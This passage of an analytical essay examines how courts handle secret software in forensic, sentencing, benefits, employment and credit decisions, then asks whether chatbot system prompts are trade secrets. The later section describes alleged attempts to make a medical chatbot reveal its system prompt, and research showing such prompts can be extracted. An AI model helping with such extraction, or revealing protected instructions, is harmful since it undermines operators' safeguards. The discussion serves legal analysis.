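The clearest case of an undocumented change is in the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), a DNA program developed by New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner. Like TrueAllele, it calculates likelihood ratios for mixed samples. The office used it in about 1,350 criminal investigations between 2011 and 2017 and for years refused to let defence experts examine it, even under a protective order. In 2016 the federal judge in *United States v. Johnson* required the office to give the defence the source code under a protective order.

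Nathaniel Adams, the engineer who later filed the declaration in *Pickett*, carried out the review. *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System* recounts that he found a function that discarded data, contrary to what the laboratory had told courts and written in peer-reviewed papers. The news organisation ProPublica, with a clinic at Yale, then asked the judge to unseal the material. She released the experts' findings and the code, and ProPublica put the code online.

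*The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019) explains how the function works. FST compares DNA at 15 positions. At each position, the function adds up the frequencies of the sample's variants in each of four reference populations. If the total reaches 97 per cent in any population, FST ignores that position.

Suppose a sample shows five variants at one position that together make up 98 per cent of those in one population. Only about one person in 25 there carries a variant outside the five. If the suspect is one of them, the position is evidence that the suspect did not contribute to the sample, though a contributor's DNA sometimes fails to show up. If both of the suspect's variants are among the five, the position is weak evidence against the suspect. FST discards the evidence in both cases.

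The laboratory started using FST in April 2011, soon took it offline for maintenance, and brought the modified program back in June. The laboratory did not report the change to the state commission that had approved the program. In 2017 an assistant director, Eugene Lien, defended this in an affidavit, saying the modification "did not affect the methodology of the program". Matthews and colleagues, who include Adams and two defence lawyers, tested that claim by running FST with the function on and off. The function discarded data in 104 of the 439 mixtures from the laboratory's validation study. This is hard to reconcile with Lien's claim, although they found no sign that the laboratory meant to disadvantage defendants.

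The effect on results was smaller and went in both directions. FST reports include a verbal label, such as "moderate" or "strong" support. In 1,245 comparisons with people who had contributed DNA, the function changed the label in 36, and in three of those it turned a correct inclusion into a false exclusion.

The team also compared 40 affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed to them. They report that the function skewed the ratios towards inclusion, but it did not increase the number of false inclusions in this test. Their table shows 23 in 28,000 comparisons both with the function on and with it off, because as many people dropped out of the falsely included group as joined it. The change could still have been serious for the people who joined.

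A second team, Gasston, Kruijver and colleagues (2020), also got mixed results in *An examination of aspects of the probabilistic genotyping tool*, where they built a near copy of FST's model and applied it to three-person mixtures. On average, ignoring a position favoured the suspect when the sample showed six variants there and worked against the suspect when it showed five.

The Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, went further in *Pickett*, stating that the review had shown FST to be unreliable and that it "had to be eliminated". The laboratory stopped using FST in 2017, but the measurements support a narrower criticism, which is that the laboratory changed the program after its approval, told nobody outside, and left defendants unable to know whether the change had affected their results.

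### STRmix and TrueAllele

The same passage in *Pickett* cites STRmix as another program in which code review exposed errors. According to the judges, analysts discovered misleading results in 2015 after the program's owners had to reveal its source code. The developers disputed this two weeks later in STRmix (2021), saying that laboratory analysts in Queensland, Australia, had noticed the error while using the program.

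The error affected 60 criminal cases, according to the *Pickett* briefs, and the laboratory issued new statements in 24 of them. The developers answered that the error had changed the ratio in only some of the 60, and only slightly. They also said the laboratory had made every correction before the case came to court. Some of the reissued ratios stayed the same because Australian laboratories cap the reported figure at 100 billion. A check of more than 20,000 cases in South Australia and New Zealand found the error in 22.

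By February 2021 the developers had counted 14 coding errors in released versions. Users or the team noticed three through odd results. They found the other 11 by calculating intermediate results separately and comparing them with the program's. Defence experts and others had inspected the code three times by then, and the developers said none of the inspections had found an error that affected performance. They acknowledged that the code contained some errors at the time that slightly affected results.

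This is good evidence against the account in *Pickett* of how the Queensland error was discovered, and against relying too much on code review. It is weaker evidence that the inspections found nothing important, because the count comes from the developers, and inspectors who sign confidentiality agreements cannot freely publish a different one. Adams, who read the code under a protective order, testified in a Washington State case, *State v. Fair*, that he had learned important things from it that he could not have learned elsewhere. The judge wrote that Adams had identified issues that "negatively affected the functioning of the software". The STRmix team replied that those words do not appear in Adams's testimony, but the protective order kept him from giving the details that could settle the dispute.

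The public record on TrueAllele contains even less. As Bove remarked, the expert who had read its code in *Ellis* did not link any defect in it to Anderson's result. Perlin agreed at the *Anderson* hearing that a coding error could hypothetically change a likelihood ratio, but said extensive testing had produced no such case.

### Which faults would testing catch?

Black-box testing is best at catching a wrong method when it produces clearly wrong answers. Given a sample of known strength, an Alcotest with the doubled tolerance would usually still report about the right number, so laboratory testing would probably have missed the fault. It appeared when people compared results from ordinary use. About 5 per cent of drivers needed a third breath under the old tolerance, but third breaths seem to have all but disappeared in a county that used the doubled tolerance. Anyone with both counties'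 records could have seen the difference.

Testing can find a coding mistake if the tests include the conditions that trigger it. To trigger the Alcotest's memory error, a tester would need two breaths that disagreed, a third breath, and a second fuel-cell reading lower than all the others. Even then, the machine would report another of its genuine readings, which could be close enough to the true value to pass the test. A tester who recalculated the result from the six printed readings would see the mistake immediately. The same kind of check revealed most of the known STRmix errors. It is possible only if a program shows its intermediate results.

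An undocumented change is the hardest of these faults to catch through testing, because the program may still perform well overall. In the experiment with 700 people, a tester who only counted FST's false inclusions would have found no difference between the original and modified versions. Comparing the ratios both versions produced for the same mixtures would have easily exposed the change, because it affected so many mixtures. The laboratory could have made that comparison, but defendants had neither version, and the original code is still not public.

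Outsiders who have the current program therefore also need earlier versions, or at least a complete record of what programmers changed, to check for undocumented changes. Such a record depends on the judgement of the people who keep it, and New York's laboratory did not think its change needed reporting.

Reading the code can fill some of these gaps. The Champion (2018), a magazine for defence lawyers, compares it to seeing a house's blueprints rather than only walking through the house. The comparison is fair, but the Alcotest's reviewers had the code and still missed the fuel-cell adjustment. Questioning the programmer under oath for a few hours may be as useful as weeks of reading the code. It also helps if the buyer is free to examine the product. New Jersey's contract for the Alcotest prohibited the state from reverse-engineering it, according to the Forensic Research Group's *The Untestable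 Drunk Driving Test* (2010).

### Cybercheck

Police have used a tool called Cybercheck to place suspects near crimes, but outsiders could neither read its code nor properly test its results. Its Canadian maker, Global Intelligence, says that it uses machine learning to search the web for public information such as social media profiles and email addresses. NBC News reported in a 2024 investigation, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, that nearly 300 agencies had used it in almost 8,000 cases by 2023.

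In one case, two men in Akron, Ohio, faced murder charges over a fatal robbery. A Cybercheck report placed both at the scene because a device linked to a suspect's online profile had supposedly tried to connect to a security camera's Wi-Fi. Defence experts could not find the social media accounts the report cited. The tool's creator, Adam Mosher, testified that its conclusions in the case were 98.2 per cent accurate. In another Akron case, he said the University of Saskatchewan had peer-reviewed the software, but a university spokesman said it had not.

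Courts that pressed for Cybercheck's method did not get it. In the case of Javion Rankin, another Akron murder defendant, Mosher refused to disclose the method because he said it was proprietary, so the judge barred the evidence. Prosecutors appealed, saying the ruling had "destroyed" their chance of an effective prosecution, and Rankin was released during the appeal. In New York, a judge excluded Cybercheck evidence because prosecutors had not shown that the tool was reliable or well accepted. That is a useful precedent for defendants, because secrecy then hurts the side that wants to use the evidence.

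Inspecting the source code alone might not have shown whether the reports were accurate. According to the defence in the robbery case, Cybercheck does not keep the data it uses to build its profiles. Mosher explained that the software processes data rather than collecting it, and that the files are very large. An inspector who had the code but not that data could not repeat the search, because the web would have changed. So nobody outside the company can tell whether a doubtful report came from a bad method, a coding mistake or something else.

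The reports themselves gave some grounds for suspicion. One account quoted in The Week's *Questions arise over the use of an AI crime-fighting tool* called it implausible that one profile had the same number of hits, from the same routers at the same time, on two different days. New York state police cited Cybercheck when they charged a man in 2023 with a murder committed 20 years earlier. *News 12 uncovers ‘questionable’ AI evidence used by state police* (Gomez, 2024) reported that an investigator and Cybercheck's founder had known of prosecutors' concerns about the tool.

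Prosecutors in Akron's county withdrew Cybercheck evidence from four murder cases after defence lawyers challenged its reliability, according to a timeline in the AI Incident Database. Nobody challenged the evidence in the murder cases of Salah Mahdi and Adarus Black in the same county, and concerns arose only after the men had been convicted.

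## What must be explained to people judged by secret software?

Judges and officials also use secret software in decisions where nobody has to prove guilt. It has contributed to prison sentences, care budgets, dismissals of teachers and refusals of credit. The rules of evidence that governed the DNA cases mostly do not apply to these decisions, so people who object usually argue that the procedure was unfair. In the United States they rely on due process, the constitutional rule that government must use fair procedures before taking away someone's liberty or property. In the European Union they rely mainly on data-protection law.

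Telling a person why they got a result is different from disclosing the rules, code or data behind every result. A short letter can give the true reason for a refusal while the code stays secret. Even someone with the complete code may not know which figure in their own file caused the refusal.

### Warning the judge

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge then received a report that included scores from COMPAS, a program that rates a person's risk of reoffending from one to ten by comparing their history with data on other offenders. Loomis scored high on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. He was sentenced to six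 years in prison followed by five of supervision.

Northpointe, which made COMPAS, treated the program as a trade secret and did not reveal how it weighted the factors or turned them into scores. Loomis could see the scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, which included 12 arrests. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court reasoned that he could check those answers and argue that other information showed the scores were wrong.

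This would have helped Loomis if one of the answers had been false, although he could not have shown how much correcting it would lower his score. He could not have used it to find a badly chosen weight or an unsuitable comparison group. His expert, David Thompson, testified that the sentencing court did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

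The secrecy also left it unclear how COMPAS used gender. Loomis contended that the program counted gender as a risk factor, while the state said that it only compared each offender with others of the same gender. The Supreme Court did not establish which was true, but still concluded that using gender made the scores more accurate. It is hard to see how the judges could be confident of that without knowing how the program used gender.

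The court let judges go on using COMPAS under certain limits. They may not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and the scores cannot be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision. Judges must also give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any report containing the scores has to include these warnings:

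- Northpointe has kept the weighting of factors secret.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether the program disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- Nobody has yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population, and its users must keep checking its accuracy as populations change.
- Northpointe developed it for decisions by the corrections department, not for sentencing.

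Loomis's sentence stood because the trial judge said it would have been the same without the scores. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. Northpointe's successor, equivant, told customers in a document titled *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* that the state could continue to use COMPAS.

Loomis's case gives some reason to doubt that warnings work. The report on him already included a warning that risk scores were not intended to determine the severity of a sentence or whether an offender went to prison. The prosecutor still called the scores factors in determining the appropriate sentence, and the judge mentioned them when ruling out probation. The Supreme Court accepted that the judge had given them little or no weight, partly because of the judge's later account. But the three high scores could have influenced the judge without the judge realizing it.

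A warning about secrecy also doesn't help the judge work out whether this defendant's score is too high or too low, so a careful judge can only trust it a little less. The warning about validation is more useful because a state can act on it. Researchers can compare old scores with what people went on to do, without seeing the code. The court described a 2010 study for California's prison service that found that the general reoffending scale met the conventional standard of accuracy but the violence scale did not.

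### Letting people check their own scores

A federal court demanded much more of Idaho in a dispute over care budgets. Through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities, the state pays for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities to live at home or in the community instead of in institutions. In 2011 its Department of Health and Welfare cut many of their budgets, some by more than half, according to Courthouse News. The ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represented them, says on its *K.W. v. Armstrong* case page that the department at first called the reasons for the cuts "trade secrets".

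The software that set the budgets was fairly simple. An assessor visited each person, ticked boxes about needs such as help with feeding or dressing, and typed in the answers. The software started from a fixed sum and added or subtracted an amount for each answer. For one participant, K.C., it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, which made $30,167.94 before further adjustments.

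The participants' lawyers obtained an injunction that stopped the cuts and made the department hand over documents about its calculations, which let them investigate where the dollar amounts came from. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the US District Court for the District of Idaho describes how the department started with 3,512 participants' records but built the tool from only 733. It threw out about 1,300 records as plainly wrong, and many others had missing data or identity numbers that matched nothing in its systems. One record gave a participant's budget as $24 million.

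Department staff estimated that the tool gave 10 to 15 per cent of participants too little, but they had never checked. Before the department stopped having people review the tool's figures, reviewers had raised 62 per cent of the budgets they reconsidered. People with inadequate budgets were presumably more likely to ask for a review, so the share of all budgets that were too low was probably smaller. Judge B. Lynn Winmill still found the tool so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits.

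Participants also wanted to use a 20-page scoring booklet in their appeals. Assessors used it to rate how well someone managed tasks such as asking for food to be passed, then copied the scores by hand onto worksheets. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The department let participants look at the questions but not copy them, and its hearing officers refused to require the department to provide the booklet for appeals. The publisher, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, feared that it would lose money and that people would prepare answers in advance.

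Winmill applied the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court decision on due process. Under this test, a court considers what the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to cause a mistaken loss, how much another safeguard would help, and how much it would burden the government. The budgets were vital to the participants, and mistakes in scoring were likely. A protective order covering only the necessary pages could remove most of the harm to the publisher. Winmill therefore ordered the department to plan how participants could see the relevant parts of the booklet and present them on appeal.

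The department also had to improve the budget tool and test it regularly, define the "health and safety" standard its managers used on appeal, and make sure every participant had a competent representative. People who cannot read a disclosure benefit from it only if someone else can use it for them. Almost 39 per cent of participants had no legal guardian, and a service coordinator testified that most of her clients could not read the notice about their budget.

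The ruling also helps clarify what counts as an explanation. Winmill rejected the department's third draft of the notice because it let an assessor tick a box marked "observed or verified" and add nothing. If the notice told a man that his budget had fallen because he was now better at dressing himself, he would need to know whether the assessor had watched him dress or had relied on someone else's remark before he could dispute it.

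In a partial settlement, the department agreed that participants and the public could inspect and copy its budget-setting methods. It later promised to replace the tool and chose an assessment called the SIS-A. Its publisher, a professional association called AAIDD, refused to let participants see the user's manual. The department instead offered them their ratings, the scoring key and a description of the calculation.

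In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2023), Magistrate Judge Candy Dale refused to approve a ban on sharing AAIDD's manual for assessors. Only the manual told assessors what to consider when rating an item such as "interacting with community members", so without it a participant could not show that an assessor had rated the item wrongly. She suggested either conditional access to the manual or independent assessors who knew it and could testify for participants. The need for secrecy was also doubtful, because AAIDD sold the manual on its website without requiring buyers to certify their qualifications.

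AAIDD stopped working with Idaho rather than share the manual. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2025), Winmill held the department in civil contempt for missing a June 2022 deadline for the new tool, but did not blame it for choosing the SIS-A. The participants' lawyers had helped evaluate the options, and apparently nobody had foreseen a problem with the manual. The Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026) reports that the department has had to go "back to square one". The settlement lets participants keep their earlier budgets if those are higher, which has protected them from much of the harm of the delay.

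A buyer can avoid this problem by asking, before signing a contract, whether the people a tool assesses may see its scoring rules. Once a department depends on a supplier, a court can order the department to be fair but may not be able to make the supplier keep providing the tool.

### Refusing to rely on the score

Houston's school district rated its teachers partly by value-added scores, which use test results to estimate how much each teacher contributed to pupils' progress. Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* that the scores formed a significant part of evaluations between 2011 and 2016, and that teachers could lose their jobs over them. The software company SAS calculated the scores and, according to Midpage's case summary *Houston Federation of Teachers*, kept its source code, equations, decision rules and underlying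 data secret. The district never audited the results.

Seven teachers and their union sued the Houston Independent School District in 2014. *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2017) was the first decision in its region on using privately developed algorithms to dismiss public school teachers. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith found that teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores (quoted in Ravitch, 2017, *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston*).

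Even a teacher who somehow proved a mistake could not have had it corrected. The district had told teachers that it could not recalculate one score without rerunning the analysis for everyone. This would cost the district money and might change all the other teachers' results. Smith was troubled that the district put cost before accuracy, but was more concerned that one wrong score could affect every other teacher's, according to an extract in *Audrey Amrein Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM* (Ravitch, 2017).

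Smith favored stopping the district from relying on the scores over making SAS reveal its method. An education blog post, Curmudgucation's *Houston Court Throws Out VAM* (2017), reports that he considered overturning the policy the proper remedy when high-stakes employment decisions are based on secret algorithms. The ruling did not itself overturn the policy, but it allowed the due-process claim to go to trial, and the district settled in October 2017. According to the AFT, the national teachers' union, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores they could not independently test or challenge.

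This remedy suits cases where the decision-maker has other evidence. SAS keeps its software secret, and the district can still judge teachers by watching them teach. The remedy would be less useful in Idaho, where the department has to set a budget for every participant and so needs a workable replacement for its tool. The district's promise also covers only dismissals, although the district had used the scores for bonuses too.

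People can make the constitutional argument only against public bodies. Those suing Workday over its hiring software, or UnitedHealth over care it would not pay for, have to seek similar information through discovery.

### Releasing the whole program

Spain's Supreme Court went furthest towards disclosing a system. BOSCO is a government program that determines who gets the "social voucher", which helps poorer households with energy costs. Civio, a Spanish transparency campaign group, asked for its source code in 2018. In February 2019, Spain's transparency council granted access to the technical documentation and test results but refused to release the code. Civio reported that year that BOSCO was denying the voucher to people entitled to it.

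People can find errors of this kind without the code by comparing a description of the program's checks with the conditions the law sets for the voucher. But the code may do something that its description leaves out, as New York's DNA software did.

Two lower courts accepted the government's objections to releasing the code. The government argued that the code was its intellectual property and, citing two technical assessments, that publishing it would be dangerous. In one, a ministry official warned that someone could access applicants' personal data or use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency. In the other, an expert from the National Cryptologic Centre claimed that publishing any source code creates vulnerabilities.

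The Supreme Court rejected both objections in September 2025, in judgment 1119/2025. On intellectual property, it found that the government had not explained how disclosure would cause harm. It also considered the government's claim weaker than a company's would be, because the government owned BOSCO and used it to provide a public service, with no plans to sell it.

On security, the judges accepted that publishing code can carry risks but criticised the lower courts for accepting the two assessments uncritically. If publication were always a security breach, nobody could obtain the code of any public program. Developers can foresee most of the risks and design the software to withstand them, and outside readers may find weaknesses that the government has missed. Civio had pointed to Spain's Covid contact-tracing app, which outsiders had helped to improve after its code was published. The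 court also agreed with Civio that the government could release the program without releasing any applicant's data.

The judges gave particular weight to the number of people an error could harm, because a wrong rule in BOSCO could deny the voucher to thousands, while an official who misreads a form harms one applicant. The program decided automatically and without giving reasons, and there was no independent authority to check it.

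Civio, which won the case, reads the judgment as covering every public algorithm that affects citizens, which may be too broad. The court still expects judges to weigh specific risks in each case, and a private company that licenses software to many governments could show more commercial harm than the Spanish state did. The reasoning is strongest for programs like BOSCO, which apply legal conditions that are already public.

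Civio's later notice, *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard*, announces an English translation of the judgment. It describes the order to release BOSCO's code but does not mention a release or any findings from the code. So it remains unclear whether reading the code would reveal more errors than the documents did.

### Explaining one result

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not depend on anything being published. The Court of Justice of the European Union set out what the right requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

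An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the court calls CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the score it showed her suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate. The agency supplied nothing more, but the city authority in charge of enforcement decided that the agency had done enough, so CK had to go back to court.

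The Vienna court that heard CK's case appointed an expert, who thought she should get the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice defined the right to an explanation largely by what the person can understand. The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can tell which data it used and how it reached the result. People need this explanation because the GDPR also lets them contest an automated decision, which they can't do effectively without knowing the reasons for it.

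Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard on its own, because most people could not understand either. The court noted that the GDPR does not necessarily require companies to disclose the full algorithm. It suggested that a company could instead tell people how much a change in their data would have affected the result.

Suppose a lender requires a score of 500 and an applicant gets 480. A formula with thirty weighted terms would be of little use to most applicants. It would be much more useful to learn that the lender's records show three changes of address in two years, and that the score would have been 520 with only one. An applicant who had moved only once would then know what to dispute.

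This approach is weak because the company chooses what to report. Many changes could have raised the score, and the company might mention a harmless one and leave out an embarrassing or unlawful factor. An explanation can also be false. The explanation given to CK did not match the decision, and the Court of Justice ruled that if the Vienna court confirmed the discrepancy, the agency would have to explain how it had reached the unfavourable result.

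The ruling partly limits companies' use of trade secrets to withhold information. Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data if this would endanger a business secret. The Court of Justice held that a country cannot decide this in advance with a general rule. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see.

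This takes the decision away from the company, which has an interest in the outcome. As with in camera review, an authority might miss a factual error that CK would recognise, but it can compare the explanation with the actual system, which she can't do.

An organisation might try to avoid this right by having an employee approve every result, so that the decision is no longer fully automated. The Court of Justice made this harder in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA by ruling that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation.

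Enforcement may be the greater difficulty. The Court of Justice left the Vienna court to decide what CK should receive, and national courts and authorities have to weigh the competing interests again in each new dispute. CK had won a judgment more than five years before that ruling, and few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for that long.

### Which remedy would let a person correct a mistake?

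What must be explained depends on the kind of mistake. The person's file may contain a wrong fact, the program may apply a wrong rule to everyone, or a statistical score may predict badly.

| Remedy | Wrong fact in the file | Wrong rule for everyone | Score that predicts badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution to the judge (*Loomis*) | Does not reveal it | Does not reveal it | Raises the possibility |
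| Access to one's own scoring records (*K.W.*) | Usually reveals it | May reveal it | Does not reveal it |
| Explanation of the result (*Dun & Bradstreet*) | Usually reveals it | Reveals it if the explanation states the rule | Rarely reveals it |
| Full source code (BOSCO) | Does not reveal it | Reveals it to a skilled reader | Reveals it only with test data |
| Dropping the score (Houston) | Limits the harm without finding the mistake | Limits the harm without finding the mistake | Limits the harm without finding the mistake |

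In the hypothetical benefits office, warning the caseworker that the assistant's instructions were confidential would not have revealed that the assistant counted the loan as income. Without the assistant, the caseworker would have added up the income by hand and might well have left out the loan. But people the office had already refused would not have benefited unless it reopened their cases.

A good explanation would have settled the matter in one sentence by saying that the office counted 1,550 as income, made up of 1,250 in earnings and a 300 deposit. The applicant could have seen what was wrong without even the system prompt.

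But explaining a decision to one applicant corrects only that applicant's case. Other people with loans may not appeal, perhaps because they assume the office knows the rules. If the office published the instruction about deposits, an advice charity could spot the conflict with the scheme's rules and challenge it for all of them. This is the best argument for publishing instructions as well as explaining decisions, and it applies most clearly to public bodies that make thousands of similar decisions.

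The Idaho case supports using both. Participants needed their own scoring sheets to dispute their budgets, but no single sheet could have shown that the department had built the tool from a fifth of its records. Lawyers and experts discovered that by analyzing the department's data, which was expensive enough that the court awarded the participants about $400,000 in interim legal fees. Someone disputing a single budget could not have paid for that work.

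An explanation doesn't help if nobody can change the result. Idaho's hearing officers could send a case back to the official who had decided it, but could not alter a budget. Houston's school district would not recalculate a single score. An organisation that explains a decision should also be able to correct the record, rerun the calculation and replace the decision.

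## Can a system prompt be a trade secret, and does it stay secret?

A system prompt can probably be a trade secret under American law if it is original enough to be worth copying and its owner guards it properly. No court seems to have settled the question. OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, raised it in lawsuits against competitors in 2025, but it withdrew or settled all of them.

### The OpenEvidence lawsuits

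OpenEvidence runs a chatbot that answers doctors' clinical questions from the medical literature. In February 2025 it sued Pathway Medical, a competitor in Montreal, and Pathway's co-founder and chief medical officer, Louis Mullie. The company alleged in its *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) that Mullie registered with the identification number of a medical professional in Florida and then sent dozens of messages designed to make the chatbot reveal its system prompt.

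Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case. Its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) describes a single 15-minute chat in which the chatbot kept replying that the question was outside its scope. Mullie is licensed in Canada, so he had no American number of his own. Pathway pointed out that he had registered under his real name. Pathway also accused OpenEvidence's technical lead of posing as a doctor to open a Pathway account.

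In June 2025 OpenEvidence brought similar suits against two more competitors, Doximity and Veracity Health. Doximity then bought Pathway, and OpenEvidence withdrew the Pathway suit in October to pursue the same allegations against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). It settled with Veracity Health about a week later. Doximity asked the judge to dismiss the remaining case and countersued, accusing OpenEvidence of spreading false information. Hughes (2026) reported on 20 October 2026, in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, that OpenEvidence and Doximity had also settled.

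### What exactly is the secret?

A company that sues under the Defend Trade Secrets Act must identify its secret, and the secret must meet the Act's definition. Pathway objected that OpenEvidence had called its prompt a "blueprint", a "brain" and a "crown jewel" but had not shown the text to the judge, even under seal.

This objection was strong because a judge cannot tell from metaphors like these whether a prompt contains original clinical reasoning or ordinary instructions to be polite and cite sources. OpenEvidence may have worried about giving a competitor's lawyers the text it was suing to protect, but courts have long handled that problem with sealed filings and protective orders.

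### Is a prompt worth anything to a competitor?

Some prompts, such as "answer doctors' questions and cite your sources", have no value as secrets because any competitor could write them in a minute. A long prompt with tested examples of how to weigh conflicting clinical trials has value because it could save a competitor months of trial and error. OpenEvidence said its prompt was the product of years of investment and experimentation.

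The complaint also credits the company's success to a model trained for medicine, a constant supply of new research and a partnership with the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A competitor who had only the prompt would have none of these. That makes "crown jewel" sound like an exaggeration, but it would not defeat the claim, since the Act requires only that secrecy give the information some independent value, actual or potential. Camilla Hrdy, a law professor at Rutgers, said of the Pathway case that nobody yet knew what AI companies would treat as their crown jewels, or how hard it would be to reverse engineer them.

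The product also reveals part of any prompt. In a 2025 article for Law Bulletin Media, the lawyers Jennifer Kenedy and Jorden Rutledge note that users can see how a chatbot formats its answers and whether it displays sources. At most, a trade secret covers the instructions that users can't work out from the answers.

### Did the owner protect it?

OpenEvidence described fairly thorough precautions. Only a handful of employees could see the prompt, and all staff signed confidentiality agreements. The company encrypted its code, trained the model not to reveal its instructions and banned suspicious accounts, and its terms of use prohibited attempts to extract the prompt.

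These measures would probably be enough for a document that stayed inside the company. A system prompt is harder to protect because the software gives it to the model along with each user's question, and the model's answers can reveal it to people outside the company. The law requires only reasonable protection, but the standard for what is reasonable may rise as prompts become easier to extract. The lawyers Gershenson and Pope (2026) warn in *Trade Secrets 2026* that companies could end up in an arms race and spend too much on defences.

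Terms of use may offer weaker protection than they appear to. Pathway argued that OpenEvidence's terms were unenforceable against unregistered visitors under Massachusetts law because those visitors never had to click to accept them. Even if a court agreed, the argument would help Mullie less than it would help an unregistered visitor, because he had registered.

### Is asking for the prompt improper?

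The hardest part of the test is deciding whether getting a chatbot to reveal its prompt counts as improper means. The source code of ordinary software can stay secret even if millions of people own the product, because customers receive a compiled program from which the code is hard to reconstruct. Chatbots, however, are built to give helpful answers. Gershenson and Pope think a court could well find a prompt "readily ascertainable" if a user with legitimate credentials can get it just by asking. The owner would then have to argue that asking for the prompt is improper, for example because it breaks the terms of use.

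OpenEvidence compared normal testing of a competitor's chatbot to a soda maker tasting another company's drink, and Mullie's messages to sneaking onto the premises for the recipe. Kenedy and Rutledge present the opposing argument that the law lets people take a product apart to learn how it works. They cite a 2012 federal court ruling in California that breaking a product's terms does not turn reverse engineering into improper means.

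Neither comparison fits very well. A person who talks a chatbot into reciting its instructions has neither worked them out by studying the product nor broken in. It is more like persuading a shop assistant to read out a recipe, where it matters what the customer said to get it. The Act lists misrepresentation among improper means, so the borrowed Florida number could have hurt Pathway's case more than the wording of the messages.

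Pathway answered that Mullie could have typed the same messages into the public version of the chatbot without an account. This is only partly convincing because, according to OpenEvidence, the public version allowed just two questions a week, so dozens of attempts would have taken months, and it used a model trained on less data.

### Did anyone obtain it?

Pathway's simplest defence was that it never got the prompt. It argued that the Act covers acquiring, disclosing or using a secret, but not trying to acquire one. OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway had obtained at least some information about the prompt, but only "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when they suspect something but cannot yet show it. The Act also lets courts forbid threatened misappropriation, which may be why OpenEvidence repeatedly alleged in its complaint that Pathway had acquired or "threatened to acquire"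 the prompt.

If the chatbot had refused every request, OpenEvidence's precautions had worked, but there was no theft to sue over. Proof that the chatbot had complied with one would have supported the claim of theft but cast doubt on the precautions.

In June 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit in which xAI accused OpenAI of taking trade secrets through former xAI employees. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, even xAI's revised complaint did not plausibly allege that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information. A company that can only guess what a competitor learned from its chatbot would face the same difficulty, although the xAI case did not involve chatbots revealing prompts.

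### What happens to the claim if prompts leak?

Research in 2026 found that outsiders could recover system prompts from leading models, but large public collections of prompts already existed. Neumann and colleagues gathered 1,309 prompts in July 2025 for *Who Controls the Conversation?*, only 32 of them from official channels. The rest came from collections on the code-sharing site GitHub, which mix prompts extracted from closed products with others from open-source software and custom chatbots.

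A leak does not automatically end a trade-secret claim. The owner can still sue a competitor who obtained the text by deception. But once the text is on a public website that the whole industry reads, it is generally known and the owner has little left to protect. The owner can then write a new prompt, which may be secret until somebody recovers it too. A judge therefore needs to know which version is in dispute before accepting that it is secret.

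The research also makes it harder to argue that a company has protected a prompt well if its only protection is an instruction telling the model not to reveal it. A company that knows such instructions often fail, and still puts its most valuable ideas in the prompt, has arguably not taken reasonable care. Its lawyers could answer that the law protects people who lock their doors, even though burglars can open most locks. This answer is fair when someone used deception to get the prompt, but weaker if ordinary users can get it with little effort.

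Whether a prompt can be recovered from the product should matter even more when an affected person or a court's expert asks to see it. The makers of forensic software argued that even a supervised inspection could expose their code to competitors. That argument is weak for a prompt that competitors can already get from the product, and a protective order would deal with most of the remaining risk.

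Leaks are still a poor substitute for disclosure. A model asked for its instructions may leave some out or make some up, and outsiders usually have nothing to compare the result with. Neumann and colleagues could check prompts against the software only for open-source products. In the invented benefits office, the refused applicant never talks to the assistant, so they could not try to extract its prompt. A leaked copy would also be weak evidence on appeal unless the office confirmed that it was genuine and in use on the day of the decision.

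### Reasons for hiding prompts, and the replies

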